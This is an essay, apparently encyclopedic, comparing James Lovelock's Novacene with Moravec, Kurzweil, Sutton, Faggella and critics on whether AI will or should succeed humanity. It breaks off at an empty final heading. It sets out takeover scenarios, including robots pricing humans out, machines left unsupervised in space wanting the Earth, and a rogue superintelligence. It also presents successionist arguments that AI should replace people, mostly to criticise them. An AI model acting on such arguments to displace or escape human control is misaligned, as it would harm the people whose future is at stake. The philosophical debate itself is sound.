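# James Lovelock's Novacene compared with successionist and AI-risk views

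## What Lovelock argued in Novacene

*Novacene: The Coming Age of Hyperintelligence* (2019) is a short book in which the British scientist James Lovelock (1919–2022) predicted that electronic beings far more intelligent than people would soon become the leading intelligence on Earth. He expected them to live at peace with humans, at least at first, because they would need living things to keep the planet cool. "Novacene" is his name for this new age, which would follow the Anthropocene, the age in which human activity has shaped the whole planet.

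The roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil looked forward to machines overtaking humanity, and some writers today argue that people should want a sufficiently capable and valuable AI to inherit the future. The philosopher Nick Bostrom was more pessimistic, arguing in *Superintelligence* (2014) that nobody can count on such a machine to cooperate with humans, so its makers have to secure that cooperation in advance. Lovelock came to the subject from atmospheric chemistry, and he based his optimism on a claim about climate.

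Lovelock trained as a chemist and worked from 1961 as an independent scientist. He invented a detector and used it to show that CFCs, refrigerant gases later found to damage the ozone layer, had spread through the atmosphere as far as the Antarctic. He is best known for the Gaia theory, which he developed with the biologist Lynn Margulis in the 1970s. According to this theory, life and its surroundings form one system that keeps the Earth habitable.

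*Novacene* came out in the month Lovelock turned 100. The journalist Bryan Appleyard, who shares the credit, recalled a year later in *James Lovelock Looks Beyond Gaia* that Lovelock had produced a 55,000-word text so odd that it baffled his publisher. Appleyard spent three months shortening it, putting it in order and adding some poetry. The book has no references, which Tom Chivers, reviewing it for UnHerd, called unforgivable in a science book because readers cannot check the claims. It also means that where the book differs from Lovelock's interviews, no cited source shows which version he had evidence for.

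### Gaia and Daisyworld

The theory starts from the fact that stars like the Sun grow brighter as they age. Lovelock, as quoted in the London Review of Books, put the rise in the Sun's output at 20 per cent over 3.5 billion years, enough to have heated the Earth's surface to 50°C and sterilised it. He argued that life prevented this, mainly because plants on land and in the sea draw carbon dioxide out of the air.

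Biologists objected that this seemed to imply purpose, since organisms compete to leave offspring and nothing in natural selection would lead them to look after a planet. Lovelock answered with a computer model called Daisyworld, which he published with the atmospheric scientist Andrew Watson. Lenton and Lovelock (2001) later explained that he devised it to show that regulation on a global scale can emerge automatically.

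In *Biological homeostasis of the global environment*, Watson and Lovelock (1983) imagined a cloudless planet that orbits a slowly brightening star and has two kinds of plant, black daisies and white daisies. Bare ground reflects half the light, black daisies a quarter, and white daisies three quarters, so a patch of black daisies is warmer than its surroundings and a patch of white ones is cooler. Both kinds have the growth rate β = 1 − 0.003265 (22.5 − T)², where T is the temperature of the patch in degrees Celsius. They grow fastest at 22.5°C and not at all below 5°C or above 40°C.

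1. While the star is dim, the planet is barely warm enough for anything to grow. Black daisies have the advantage because they warm themselves. As they spread, the planet absorbs more light and heats up, which helps them spread further.
2. As the star brightens, the black patches pass their best temperature. White daisies, which stay cooler, begin to do better and take over ground. They reflect light and so cool the planet.
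3. The two kinds compete for the same bare ground and die at the same rate, so they can coexist only if they also grow at the same rate. Given the shape of the growth curve, black daisies must then sit exactly as far above 22.5°C as white daisies sit below it. With the paper's numbers that means 27.5°C and 17.5°C, however bright the star is.
4. Further brightening therefore changes the mix of daisies and leaves each kind's temperature where it was. White gains on black, and the planet's average temperature actually falls slightly while the star gets hotter.
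5. Eventually the star is too bright even for white daisies. They die, and the regulation ends with them.

The daisies regulate the planet's temperature without aiming to, and the model contains no thermostat set to a target. Watson and Lovelock also challenged the model by putting white clouds over the black daisies, so that black daisies cooled the planet too. The white daisies died out, but the temperature still held steadier than on a lifeless world. The regulation depends on daisies growing best at a certain temperature and less well above or below it.

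Lovelock and Watson warned that they were "not trying to model the Earth" and called any extrapolation to it tenuous. In *Novacene*, Lovelock dropped this caution and wrote that scaling the model up to all the Earth's plants and animals results in "the system I have called Gaia". Watson later backed away from the idea that any planet with life will regulate its climate. He suggested instead that complex life could only have evolved on a planet whose climate happened to stay stable. Scientists now widely accept the milder claim that living things strongly affect the Earth's temperature and chemistry.

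### Three uses of sunlight

Lovelock divided the history of Gaia into stages by how life uses the Sun's energy. In the first stage, organisms evolved photosynthesis, which turns sunlight into chemical energy. Their waste product, oxygen, was poisonous to much of the life at the time, but life adapted and flourished.

Lovelock dated the start of the second stage, the Anthropocene, to 1712, when Thomas Newcomen built a steam engine to pump water out of flooded coal mines. The engine gave people access to far more coal, which is sunlight that plants stored long ago, and let them turn that sunlight into mechanical work. Lovelock refused to call the Anthropocene a crime against nature because he regarded its engines and cities as products of evolution like any others.

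In the third stage, the Novacene, sunlight becomes information. Humans have begun this conversion with their instruments and computers, and electronic beings will carry it much further. Lovelock thought this change was very important because he took information to be the basic stuff of the universe and believed the cosmos was coming to know itself through the creatures that gather it. The scheme may be too neat. Krzanowski (2021), in a review also titled *Novacene*, points out that processing information takes a great deal of energy, so beings of the third stage would hardly have left the second stage behind.

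He was less exact about when the third stage begins. In an interview in the NZ Herald, he traced the beginning of the end of the Anthropocene to Guglielmo Marconi's radio signals across the Atlantic in 1901. But games of Go and chess persuaded him that the Novacene had arrived.

Peter Fisk's *James Lovelock at 100* (2019) reprints a long extract in which Lovelock discusses AlphaGo, a program from the Google-owned company DeepMind that beat a professional player at the board game go in October 2015. Computers had beaten chess champions since 1997, but Lovelock focused on how AlphaGo became so good. It combined human input with an ability to teach itself. In 2017 its descendant AlphaZero learned without human input by playing against itself, and within 24 hours it was superhuman at chess, go and shogi (Japanese chess). At chess it examined about 80,000 positions a second, compared with 70 million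 for the best conventional program. Lovelock took the difference as a sign of something like intuition, which he valued above step-by-step reasoning.

In AlphaZero, Lovelock saw autonomy combined with superhuman ability sooner than he had expected. AlphaZero was less autonomous than he made it sound, since DeepMind's engineers supplied the rules of the games and the learning method. As further evidence, he observed that no craftsman could make a phone's processor by hand, and concluded that such devices already design themselves to a significant extent.

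### The cyborgs

Lovelock called the new beings cyborgs. They are entirely nonbiological, whereas most people now take a cyborg to be part flesh and part machine. He borrowed the idea of an organism as self-sufficient as a human but made of engineered materials from Manfred Clynes and Nathan Kline, who coined the term in 1960. Lovelock's cyborgs descend from AI systems that people built, but then design and build themselves. He tentatively pictured them as spheres.

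Lovelock wanted cyborgs to count as life and as a product of evolution. In *At 100, James Lovelock Has New Ideas About Gaia and Earth's Future* (Powell 2019), he described them as another kingdom of life, alongside animals and plants. He argued that they could not have arisen directly from a planet's raw chemistry, so organic life had to come first and act as parent or midwife. He was less clear about what drives their evolution afterwards. He told Appleyard that natural selection applies to the whole process, and he told other interviewers that the cyborgs that leave the most progeny will succeed. Yet in the book he wrote that a much faster "intentional selection" will replace natural selection, because cyborgs will correct errors in their own design as soon as they find them. The two accounts are compatible if cyborgs choose their changes and then compete, but Lovelock did not spell this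 out.

The cyborgs' great advantage is speed. Signals travel far faster along a copper wire than along a nerve, and Lovelock thought cyborgs might in theory think a million times faster than people. In practice he settled on about 10,000 times, which is also how much faster he thought people are than plants. Cyborgs would still move no faster than humans, because the same physical laws apply to them, so he thought they would find travel very dull. He wrote that a flight to Australia would feel like 3,000 years to them, but that fits the million-fold figure he had just set aside. At 10,000 times, a day's journey would feel like about 27 years. The error doesn't affect his argument, but it shows how loosely he handles numbers in the book.

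Lovelock relied heavily on a comparison with plants to describe how cyborgs would see people. They would see us as "beings locked in an extraordinarily slow process of perception and action", he wrote in a passage adapted in Nautilus' *Gaia Will Soon Belong to the Cyborgs* (2020). Their scientists might put live humans on show, much as Londoners go to Kew Gardens to see plants. Lovelock meant this as reassurance, though a reader may well find it chilling. In the BBC Science Focus interview *James Lovelock*, he recalled somebody asking how a cyborg could take an interest in a creature 10,000 times slower than itself. His thought was that people go to Kew Gardens, and that they like plants and have all sorts of relationships with them.

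Lovelock thought humans would have no more control over cyborgs than a pet dog has over its owner, and he found negotiation between the two almost impossible to imagine. He hoped that people and the rest of organic life could enjoy "a peaceful retirement" during the first stage of the change. He offered no plan for that retirement, and called planning it a huge problem that technical expertise cannot solve.

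### Why he expected peace

Lovelock thought it "highly unlikely" that humans and machines would go to war, or that machines would exterminate humans. His argument, which he never set out in numbered steps, rests on five premises.

1. **Cyborgs are as vulnerable to heat as living things are.** Electronic life could in theory stand perhaps 200°C. On a planet covered in ocean, though, Lovelock held that conditions above about 50°C become so corrosive that nothing could last, cyborgs included. By what he called a remarkable chance, the upper limit for both kinds of life is almost the same.
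2. **Keeping the Earth cool takes the living world.** This is where Gaia comes in. The Sun will go on getting brighter, and on Lovelock's account organic life is the mechanism available for holding the temperature down. Remove it and the planet heats beyond anyone's tolerance.
3. **Humans are part of what the cooling takes.** Plants do the chemical work, so this premise needs a reason of its own. Lovelock told BBC Science Focus that regulation depends on continuous cooperation between the kingdoms of life, and that the human contribution is "more on the intelligence level than the metabolic level".
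4. **Cyborgs will see all this and act on it.** They will be intelligent enough to understand their position, and self-interest will do the rest. Lovelock did not rely on rules that people might build into them. He expected the cyborgs to be free of human rules and "eager to maintain our species as collaborators".
5. **The need lasts.** Cyborgs will depend on organic life for long enough to make the peace worth having. The Earth should stay habitable for several hundred million years more, which to a mind of that speed would seem close to eternity.

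If all five hold, humans are safe for the reason that a farmer's bees are safe. "Gaia will keep the peace," Lovelock wrote.

Lovelock's confidence in intelligent machines did not extend to weapons. He grew up among Quakers and was a conscientious objector in the Second World War, and a late chapter of *Novacene* is titled "Thinking Weapons". According to The Economist's *Cyborgs will save humanity, says James Lovelock*, he regarded work on autonomous weapons as both foolish and deadly. *Consequences of the Novacene* (Bio Based Press, 2020) adds that he warned against leaders who want such weapons and mostly do not understand them. This is consistent with his argument for peace, which concerns beings that pursue their own interests, whereas a weapon serves the interests of whoever launched it.

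Lovelock seems to have had films in mind more than philosophers when he argued that people need not be afraid. In the extracts and interviews, he argues against Hollywood, *The Matrix* and the wars of science fiction, and does not respond to any writer on AI risk by name. *What Can We Learn from James Lovelock's latest book Novacene*, a review, contrasts his view with those of Bostrom and Elon Musk.

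### How long the peace would last

Lovelock qualified the fifth premise. He wrote that cyborgs will need the organic world "initially at least", and elsewhere that they might prefer to collaborate with it "for a while at least". He didn't say how long this would last, and the figures he did give are hard to reconcile. He gave the cyborgs hundreds of millions of years before the Sun overwhelms them, yet told Appleyard that the Novacene might last only about a century because change would come so fast.

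Lovelock also saw how the cyborgs' need for plants to cool the Earth might end. In his account, oxygen is a nuisance to them, and the Earth has far more water than they would like. In the book he wondered whether they might move to Mars, though he told BBC Science Focus that nowhere in the solar system would suit them better than the Earth. In the same interview he said they could put up mirrors to reflect sunlight away from the planet, which would cool it without plants.

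If the cyborgs stay on Earth, Lovelock argued, they will regulate its chemistry and temperature to suit themselves. Gaia will then wear "a new inorganic coat", he wrote, and "eventually, organic Gaia will probably die". He did not expect the cyborgs to mourn humans any more than people mourn the species they came from.

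## Three meanings of "successor": Lovelock, Moravec and Kurzweil

A successor may be humanity's *offspring*, a new kind of being that people produce; a *continuation* of humanity, meaning people who have changed themselves drastically; or a *replacement*, which takes over humanity's leading role without being related to us in any way that matters. Lovelock called the cyborgs our offspring, though he expected them to inherit the Earth without missing us. Other writers use the same family terms for machines that would grow up with human values, or for machines that would be us, with our memories and a better body.

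None of these meanings of "successor" settles whether ordinary humans would live on beside the successor or disappear. Parents usually live beside their children for decades, and if some people turned themselves into machines, others might refuse and carry on as before. Writers often answer the question by accident when they choose a family word such as "child".

### Moravec's mind children

Hans Moravec built robots at Carnegie Mellon University. In *Mind Children* (1988) he argued that humans pass on two inheritances, their genes and their culture, which is the information people keep in their nervous systems, libraries and computers. Culture changes much faster than genes because an idea can spread without anyone growing a new body, but so far it has needed humans to carry it. In passages quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Hans Moravec's Mind Children*, he predicted that machines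 would eventually maintain, reproduce and improve themselves. DNA would then be "out of a job", and culture could pass from one generation of machines to the next without people.

Moravec called the machines children because they would inherit what people have learned, though none of our genes. Much of that learning is now lost when people die. The machines would also need "parental care and hovering attention" at first. In *Robot*, Moravec (1999) added that they would "grow from us, learn our skills, and share our goals and values". But he wasn't sentimental about the outcome. *Mind Children* also describes humanity being "usurped by its own artificial progeny".

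Moravec based his dates for human-level machines on the computing power needed to do the work of the retina, which he estimated in *After Life* (1989) at about a billion instructions per second. The brain has about 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina and takes up 100,000 times the space, so he chose 10,000 as a compromise and arrived at 10 trillion instructions per second for a whole brain. Ten years later, in *Rise of the Robots*, he had raised the figure tenfold and expected a robot with human intellect by 2040. He acknowledged that this forecast assumed enough computing power would eventually lead to human-level abilities.

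### Moving a mind out of a brain

Moravec wanted to take part in these developments, not just watch them. He found it disappointing to think of people living for centuries only to have ultra-intelligent machines explain their discoveries in "baby-talk". Transplanting a human brain into a robot body wouldn't help much, because the brain would keep its limited intelligence. So in *Mind Children*, and again in *After Life*, he imagined an operation, now called mind uploading, that takes the mind out of the brain.

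1. The patient lies awake with a numbed skull. A robot surgeon opens it and lays a hand full of microscopic instruments on the brain. The instruments scan the top few millimetres and record the signals passing between the neurons.
2. The surgeon writes a program that models this layer and runs it on a computer beside the table. The program receives the same inputs as the living tissue, and the surgeon adjusts it until the outputs match almost perfectly.
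3. The patient presses a button. While it is down, electrodes override the layer's own signals and substitute the program's. The patient should feel no difference, and can press and release the button until satisfied.
4. The surgeon makes the connection permanent, removes the tissue, which no longer affects anything, and moves down to the next layer.
5. Eventually the skull is empty, although the patient has never lost consciousness. The surgeon lifts out the hand, the old body dies, and the computer is connected to a new one.

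The button matters most here because the patient never reaches a moment when something is obviously missing. Moravec had been making this argument since school. According to Platt, in *Superhumanism* (1995), when a classmate insisted that no machine could ever be truly human, Moravec asked at what point the humanness would disappear if artificial parts replaced a person's neurons one at a time. The button cannot answer that question, because if the program reproduces the tissue's outputs, the patient will report feeling the same whether or not their experience has changed.

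A person who survives the operation may not remain a distinct individual. Moravec expected an uploaded mind to run a thousand times faster, to make copies of itself, and to swap memories and skills with other minds. "In the long run you will remember mostly other people's experiences," he wrote, and he accepted that life, death and identity would lose their present meaning. He said much the same in Dike Blair's *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec*, where he expected it to be hard to tell an individual from a community. Uploading thus starts as a way for one person to live on but becomes another way of handing culture to machines.

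### Moravec's retirement plan

In *Robot*, Moravec considered what would happen to people who stay human. In a passage quoted in *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), he recalls that North American mammals wiped out almost all the southern marsupials after a land bridge joined the two Americas. He thought robots would do the same to humans in a completely free market, because robot industries would bid up the price of matter, energy and space until people could not afford to live. But governments interfere with markets, and taxes on robot labour could keep people "in high style", perhaps for a long while.

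In *The Age of Robots*, Moravec (1993) described a future in which governments would tax robot companies and pay the money out as pensions, gradually lowering the retirement age towards birth. He called the result "the long, comfortable retirement of the entire original-model human race". Only humans would vote, and their main political task would be protecting their pensions. Each company would have laws built into its software, including a duty to help suppress any company that went rogue. People could improve their bodies within human limits. Anyone who wanted to go further would have to give up the vote, the pension and the right to live on Earth, and would leave with a severance payment.

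Lovelock's "peaceful retirement" resembles Moravec's, and both men compared the retired humans to pets. The Futurist's *Robots* (1999) reports that Moravec also had animals in a nature preserve in mind, which is close to Lovelock's comparison with Kew Gardens. But they had different reasons for expecting this retirement. Lovelock's cyborgs keep humans because they need a cool planet. Moravec's robots have no such need, so he relied on taxes, voting rights and built-in laws, the sort of human rules that Lovelock expected his cyborgs to be free of.

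Moravec did not expect his rules to hold for ever either. He told Platt that a company might go bankrupt and leave its research division running unsupervised in space. Such machines would evolve quickly, use up the material around them and eventually want the Earth. "I don't think humanity will last long under these conditions," he said. Joy concluded that, on Moravec's view, humans clearly face extinction.

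When Platt asked about the demise of humans, Moravec replied that the robots would be "a continuation of us", and would no more mean our extinction than a new generation of children means the extinction of its parents. This claim about kinship doesn't really answer Joy, because having children doesn't stop parents from dying. Moravec also gave a stranger reply, that the machines might trace atomic events backwards and recreate everyone in simulation. If that worked, it would at least address the survival of individual people.

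### Kurzweil's merger

Ray Kurzweil expects something closer to continuation from the start. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), he predicts that nanotechnology will let people extend their brains with layers of virtual neurons in the cloud. They will "merge with AI" and gain millions of times the computing power that biology gave them. He calls this event the Singularity and still dates it to around 2045. He dates human-level AI to 2029, a prediction he told Science Friday he first made in 1999.

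He bases both dates on what he calls the law of accelerating returns. He argues that information technology gets exponentially cheaper because each advance makes the next one easier to design. By his count, an inflation-adjusted dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power when he was writing the 2024 book as it had in 2005.

Moravec imagines a surgeon removing the brain layer by layer, whereas Kurzweil imagines adding to it. In Kurzweil's version, the successor is the same person, and nobody has to die in the process. But if the added part has millions of times the power of the original, the brain a person was born with provides less than a millionth of the merged mind's power. Kurzweil's case for continuity therefore has to depend on the change being gradual.

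In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) divides history into six epochs. The first four are physics and chemistry, biology, brains, and technology, and the merger is the fifth. In the sixth, "the universe wakes up". Future Timeline (2024) describes this as a stage when intelligence saturates all matter, even rocks become material for computing, and planets and moons act as giant computers.

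Lovelock's ending is similar. He thought cyborgs might start a process leading to "an intelligent universe", and wondered whether the final objective of intelligent life was to turn the cosmos into information. Both men also thought that we are probably alone. Lovelock reasoned that if anyone before us had built AI, it would have spread everywhere by now and astronomers would easily see it. Moravec's *After Life* closes with a similar picture of the universe as "an extended thinking entity".

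Kurzweil and Lovelock disagree about whether humans will be part of this future. In Kurzweil's version, the universe wakes up after humans have merged with their machines, so the mind that spreads is in some sense our own. In Lovelock's, humans stay behind. "The understanders of the future will not be humans but cyborgs," he wrote in the passage adapted in Nautilus. Despite his grand language, he gave the cyborgs only "a small chance" of completing whatever purpose the universe has.

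### What "offspring" asserts

Calling a machine our offspring might mean that we caused it to exist, that it has inherited our values, or that some of us survive in it. Lovelock meant only that we caused it to exist. He wrote that cyborgs will be our offspring "because the systems we made turned out to be their ...". In his account, cyborgs design and build themselves, and he did not describe human minds moving into them.

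Lovelock also left little room for an upbringing. Moravec's young machines learn from the people around them, which is how they might pick up human goals. Lovelock thought a newly built cyborg would come alive in about an hour. He compared humanity's part to that of the first photosynthesisers, which set the scene for the next stage of evolution. That comparison fits his argument better than parenthood does, because the photosynthesisers made the air that animals breathe, but animals didn't learn from them.

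Moravec made a stronger claim, which is harder to defend. He wanted the machines to share our values, but he expected both the transformed humans and the orphaned companies in space to redesign themselves continually. He called both groups "Exes" and thought their different origins would become hard to see as they exchanged designs. He argued that they would keep a core of old principles, because nobody can foresee the effects of changing them and because a reputation for decency is useful over a long life. That may be right, but he also wrote that Darwinian selection would remain the final arbiter, which means that human values would last only as long as they helped an Ex survive.

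### Two versions of a novelist

Suppose a surgeon replaces a novelist's neurons one at a time with artificial parts, while a company trains an AI on the novelist's books, letters and diaries. The surgeon's patient and the AI now both talk like the novelist.

In Moravec's view, the first is the novelist and the second is a mind child, an AI that has learned from a person without being that person. Kurzweil's merger also covers the first case fairly well, since a human mind continues in new material. It doesn't cover the AI, because nobody has merged with it, although the novelist presumably could later.

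Lovelock would sort them the other way round. To him, the rebuilt novelist would be a human with replacement parts, a cyborg in the popular sense but not in his. His cyborgs descend from systems like the AI, so its self-designed descendants would count as our offspring. The diaries make no difference, because AlphaZero, the program that impressed him by learning without human games, would do just as well as an ancestor.

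Philosophers dispute whether even the rebuilt novelist has survived. Torres (2025), in *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*, argues that an uploaded mind would not be you, because a program can be copied, and if there were two copies of you and one died, you would be both alive and dead. Torres also cites the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, who calls uploading a technologically sophisticated form of suicide. Replacing neurons in place avoids the copying problem at first, since there is only one novelist, but the problem returns once the result is a program that can be copied, as in Moravec's operation.

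A rival view makes survival depend on psychological continuity, a strong enough chain of connections between a person's beliefs, desires, perceptions and memories over time. The rebuilt novelist has that chain, but the trained AI has at best the fragments that the novelist wrote down. *AI Successors Worth Creating?* (2024), a commentary on a proposal to prepare AI successors as insurance against catastrophe, points out that on this view people could "survive human extinction" by living on in another form. The commentary calls this a "benign" extinction, though it doubts the assumptions behind it, especially if the successors were not conscious.

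### Torres on "successionism"

Journalists have recently begun using the word "successionism" for the view that AI should take humanity's place, even if humans die out. Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, objects that the word covers only half of what people in Silicon Valley want. It applies to those who would build separate AIs to displace us, but leaves out those who want to become posthuman themselves, by enhancing their bodies or uploading their minds, and who may strongly oppose being displaced by anything else.

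Torres's examples include the heads of two AI companies. Sam Altman of OpenAI has argued that people will have to merge with machines to survive, and signed up with a company that offers to preserve his brain for uploading. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has written that uploads "might someday help humanity transcend its physical limitations", though he adds that they carry risks. Neither appears to be a successionist in the usual sense. In an earlier Truthdig essay, *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman*, Torres noted that some transhumanists, who want to use technology to move beyond human limits, count posthuman descendants as part of "humanity". By that definition, *Homo sapiens* could die out without this counting as human extinction.

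Torres is right that someone can oppose replacement by AI and still want the human species as we know it to give way to something else. Torres's preferred label, "pro-extinctionist", is harder to accept. Torres separates a "coexistence view", in which humans survive alongside posthumans, from a "replacement view", in which they do not, but then treats coexistence as so implausible that people who want posthumans are in effect choosing extinction. This infers people's motives from Torres's own forecast. Someone who hopes to upload and expects their neighbours to stay human may be badly wrong about the neighbours' prospects without wanting them to disappear. Torres concedes that Amodei would probably never say in public that the species should die out.

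Writers can also disagree about which successors are unrelated to us. Torres compares separately built AIs to "an invasive species let loose on an island", with no evolutionary tie to humanity. Moravec's marsupial comparison is almost the same, yet he still called the machines our children. He could do both because he traced descent through culture, while Torres traces it through evolutionary lineage.

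## Whether replacement by AI would be good

Calling AI our child, or an invasive species, doesn't settle whether we should want it to take over. Writers on the subject often fail to separate three claims: that AI will succeed humanity, that this would be good, and that we should bring it about. Each claim needs its own argument. For example, everyone will die, but it doesn't follow that death is good or that we should hasten it.

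Lovelock asserted the first claim throughout *Novacene*. He wrote, in a passage quoted by the London Review of Books, that our time as the only beings who understand the cosmos is quickly ending, and that "we should not be afraid of this". On the second claim he mostly offered consolation, saying that understanding would spread outwards from the Earth and that the cyborgs might not entirely forget what we contributed. He came closest to the third when he wrote that we had "redeemed ourselves" for harming the Earth by acting as parents and midwives to the cyborgs. But here he was praising people for something he thought they had already done, which gives anyone who could still refuse no reason to go ahead.

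### Sutton's argument that succession is inevitable

Richard Sutton is a Canadian computer scientist who helped found reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial, error and reward. According to Rifat's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, Sutton argued at a Toronto event in 2023 that giving autonomy to advanced AI may be desirable and even necessary. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he gave four reasons why AI or technologically augmented humans will take over.

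1. No government or organisation gives humanity a single, dominant view of how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at the human level, so they will reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

Patel accepted all four, though two of them are open to doubt. People could stop short of superintelligence without agreeing on how to run the world, provided that the few governments and companies able to build it agreed not to. And the cleverest people don't usually run countries. Sutton presumably had a much larger gap in intelligence in mind, but then his argument depends on the size of the gap, which he didn't specify. His conclusion also covers Kurzweil's merger, so it doesn't imply that separate machines will replace us.

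To show that succession could be good, Sutton asked Patel to take "the point of view of the universe". He divided its history into four stages: dust, stars, life and designed entities. He argued that living things copy themselves without understanding how they work, whereas people will understand the minds they design and can therefore improve them. He thought we should be proud of starting this transition. The abstract of his talk *The future of AI* (Sutton, 2026) calls AI "the inevitable next big step in the development of the universe".

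This resembles Lovelock's history of Gaia and has the same weakness, because a later stage isn't necessarily better. For example, the Earth will enter a new stage when the Sun expands and burns it, but that won't be an improvement.

Patel mainly objected that kinship isn't enough. Nazis were human too, and we would worry about handing power to the next generation if we knew they would be Nazis. Sutton replied that most people already have little say over states or nuclear weapons, and that he is open to change because he thinks the present situation is "pretty bad". Patel answered that a Russian who disliked the tsar should still have asked what kind of change a revolution would bring before supporting it. He wanted to give AI good values, as parents try to do with children, without planning its whole future.

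Sutton doubted that there are universal values to teach, but he agreed that change should be voluntary. That is hard to reconcile with his main argument that the most intelligent things will take power whatever anyone wants, since people who decline the change would then get it anyway.

### The worthy successor

Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, argues more directly that some successors would be better than us. By a "worthy successor" he means an AI so capable and morally valuable that one would want it, rather than humanity, to shape the future. His interview series, which includes *A State-Space of Positive Posthuman Futures*, explores which posthuman intelligences "deserve to steer the future beyond humanity". His two main criteria are that the successor should be conscious and that it should keep developing new powers and new forms of value. He calls this range of powers "potentia".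 An unconscious machine that conquered us would therefore not be a worthy successor, however intelligent it was.

His argument goes roughly as follows.

1. A being's moral value depends on qualities such as consciousness and the power to create new kinds of value. Its species doesn't matter.
2. An AI could have far more of these qualities than any human.
3. Whatever has the most of them should shape the future.
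4. So if we can build such an AI, we should prefer it to ourselves.

Many people would accept that species doesn't matter in itself, since it would be wrong to torture an intelligent alien. But that doesn't settle who should shape the future. A neighbour with a richer inner life than mine has no right to my house. Faggella might answer that he is comparing whole futures, and that one full of greater minds would contain more value. Even so, someone would have to show that it is acceptable to push existing people aside to get it. He has described the successor as "above man as man is above rodents", which gives humans little reason to welcome it.

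The criteria are also hard to apply. Faggella titled the series' episode with the cosmologist Martin Rees *If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside*, but there is no agreed test for consciousness in a machine. A system that has learned from human writing can describe feelings whether or not it has any, so humans would have to make an irreversible decision using evidence they don't know how to interpret.

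Faggella knows that most people disagree with him. At an invitation-only worthy successor symposium at the New York Academy of Sciences, Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, said that AI could just be a tool for human flourishing. Faggella told Carson he was brave to come, because this was probably the only room in the country where most people would disagree with Carson.

### Intelligence without experience

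Lovelock valued understanding of the cosmos, and Faggella values consciousness and whatever new kinds of value it may lead to. Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is a movement to speed up technological progress and spread intelligence as widely as possible. Its founder, who writes as Beff Jezos, argues from physics that the universe favours futures in which matter captures more free energy (energy that can do work) and turns it into entropy (quoted in Kulveit, 2025, *The Memetics of AI Successionism*). He wants the movement to help this process along.

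Even if he is right about what the universe favours, it doesn't follow that we should want it. A forest fire uses up free energy much faster than a living forest does, but that is no reason to prefer the fire. A supporter could reply that the aim is intelligence and that using energy is only the means. But then the value comes from intelligence, and the physics no longer supports the argument.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagined a civilisation full of technical marvels with no one to enjoy them, and called it "a Disneyland with no children". Tom Chivers used the phrase to criticise Lovelock in his UnHerd review. He argued that machines might colonise the galaxy and solve scientific problems without being conscious, in which case none of it would matter.

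This objection doesn't apply to Faggella's successor, because he requires it to be conscious. It applies to accelerationists unless they add the same requirement. Lovelock's case is harder to judge. He described the cyborgs as "understanders" and seems to have assumed they would be aware, but the evidence that most impressed him was AlphaZero, which gives no sign of experiencing anything. Turning sunlight into information doesn't show awareness either, because a weather station does that.

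The philosopher Alexandre Erler also uses AlphaZero to make this point. He imagines a world where systems like it advance science, morality and culture ever further, with no conscious being to notice. He also asks how many of us would want extra years of life as a kind of sleepwalker, even if we acquired encyclopaedic knowledge or finished a great novel that nobody would ever consciously read.

Some philosophers think that knowledge, virtue and satisfied desires are good for their own sake, so a world without experience could still have value. Erler accepts that this view is coherent but doubts that such goods would be worth much without anyone to experience them. This doubt seems right, at least as a basis for action, because a disputed theory of value is not enough reason to give up a world that certainly contains experience.

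### Successors as insurance

Erler's *AI Successors Worth Creating?* replies to a more modest proposal by Andrea Lavazza and Murilo Vilaça. In *Human Extinction and AI* (2024), they argued that people should prepare AI successors in case a catastrophe, such as runaway climate change or a very deadly pandemic, wipes out humanity. They regard extinction as a tragedy and want the successors only as a fallback.

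Erler first worries that the effort would be better spent on preventing extinction. The plan also works badly if AI itself causes the disaster, because a rogue superintelligence might stop people from building the successors. Lavazza and Vilaça reply that successors already in place might be able to counter it. Erler answers that if people had friendly machines capable of that, those machines could presumably save the humans too.

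Lavazza and Vilaça also suggest that the rogue machine might itself be a tolerable successor. Erler thinks this unlikely. In the usual scenarios, the machine is an unconscious tool that nobody designed to have any value of its own. It pursues a badly specified goal, for instance by giving everyone cancer to find a cure faster.

Erler accepts that planning only for success could be irresponsible, since efforts to prevent human extinction may fail. His more serious objection is that Lavazza and Vilaça allow for successors without subjective experience, which he doubts would be worth creating. He thinks their argument works better as a case for conscious AI that inherits our better qualities. In that form, it gives people a reason to prepare a successor in case humanity dies out, but no reason to let one replace humanity while it still exists.

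### Preferring human descendants

Nina Panickssery, a critic of successionism, reaches a similar position for a different reason. She agrees that if people ought to maximise some objective value, it would be hard to explain why only biological humans could provide it. She opposes replacement because she prefers her own kind. She would not kill or sterilise her family so that smarter, kinder and happier people could replace them, and she feels the same about humanity. If human extinction were almost certain anyway, she would think it worth trying to build a good AI successor.

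She could accept gradual improvement, like the evolution of humans from chimp-like ancestors, if each generation endorsed the next. She contrasts this with a story in which chimps raise llamas for meat, and the llamas become clever and morally good, then peacefully sterilise the chimps and take over. The chimps have no reason to agree to this, though the llamas may be admirable.

One objection is that biology also gives people a desire to hurt their rivals, which they rightly try to control. Loving one's own children is different because it doesn't require harming other people's children. The preference becomes more troublesome if AIs are conscious and humans keep everything for themselves. It supports refusing to be replaced, but humans could refuse and still give such AIs a share of the future.

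Kulveit focuses more on why people come to believe successionist arguments than on the arguments themselves. People who build AI know that it may be dangerous, but they also want to see themselves as good. They may feel sad about becoming obsolete, dread a catastrophe and fear ending up on the wrong side of history. Believing in successionism relieves all this discomfort, because they can then see themselves as heroes and replacement by AI as a happy outcome. Kulveit therefore expects successionism to spread whether or not it is true, especially among people close to AI development.

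This is plausible, but it doesn't show that successionism is false, because a comforting belief can be correct. One reader replied that someone could write much the same essay about AI safety, and that it is bad form to psychologise opponents before answering them. Kulveit said he had similar concerns about the spread of doom.

He does list some direct objections in an appendix. He argues that successionists defend the modest claim that some form of succession may one day be desirable, then act as if they had shown that the forms likely to happen by default are good. He also thinks that humans could become much wiser, individually and together. A much wiser humanity might choose to hand over to AI, and its decision would deserve more respect than one made now by a few companies under commercial pressure.

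### Evolution and responsibility

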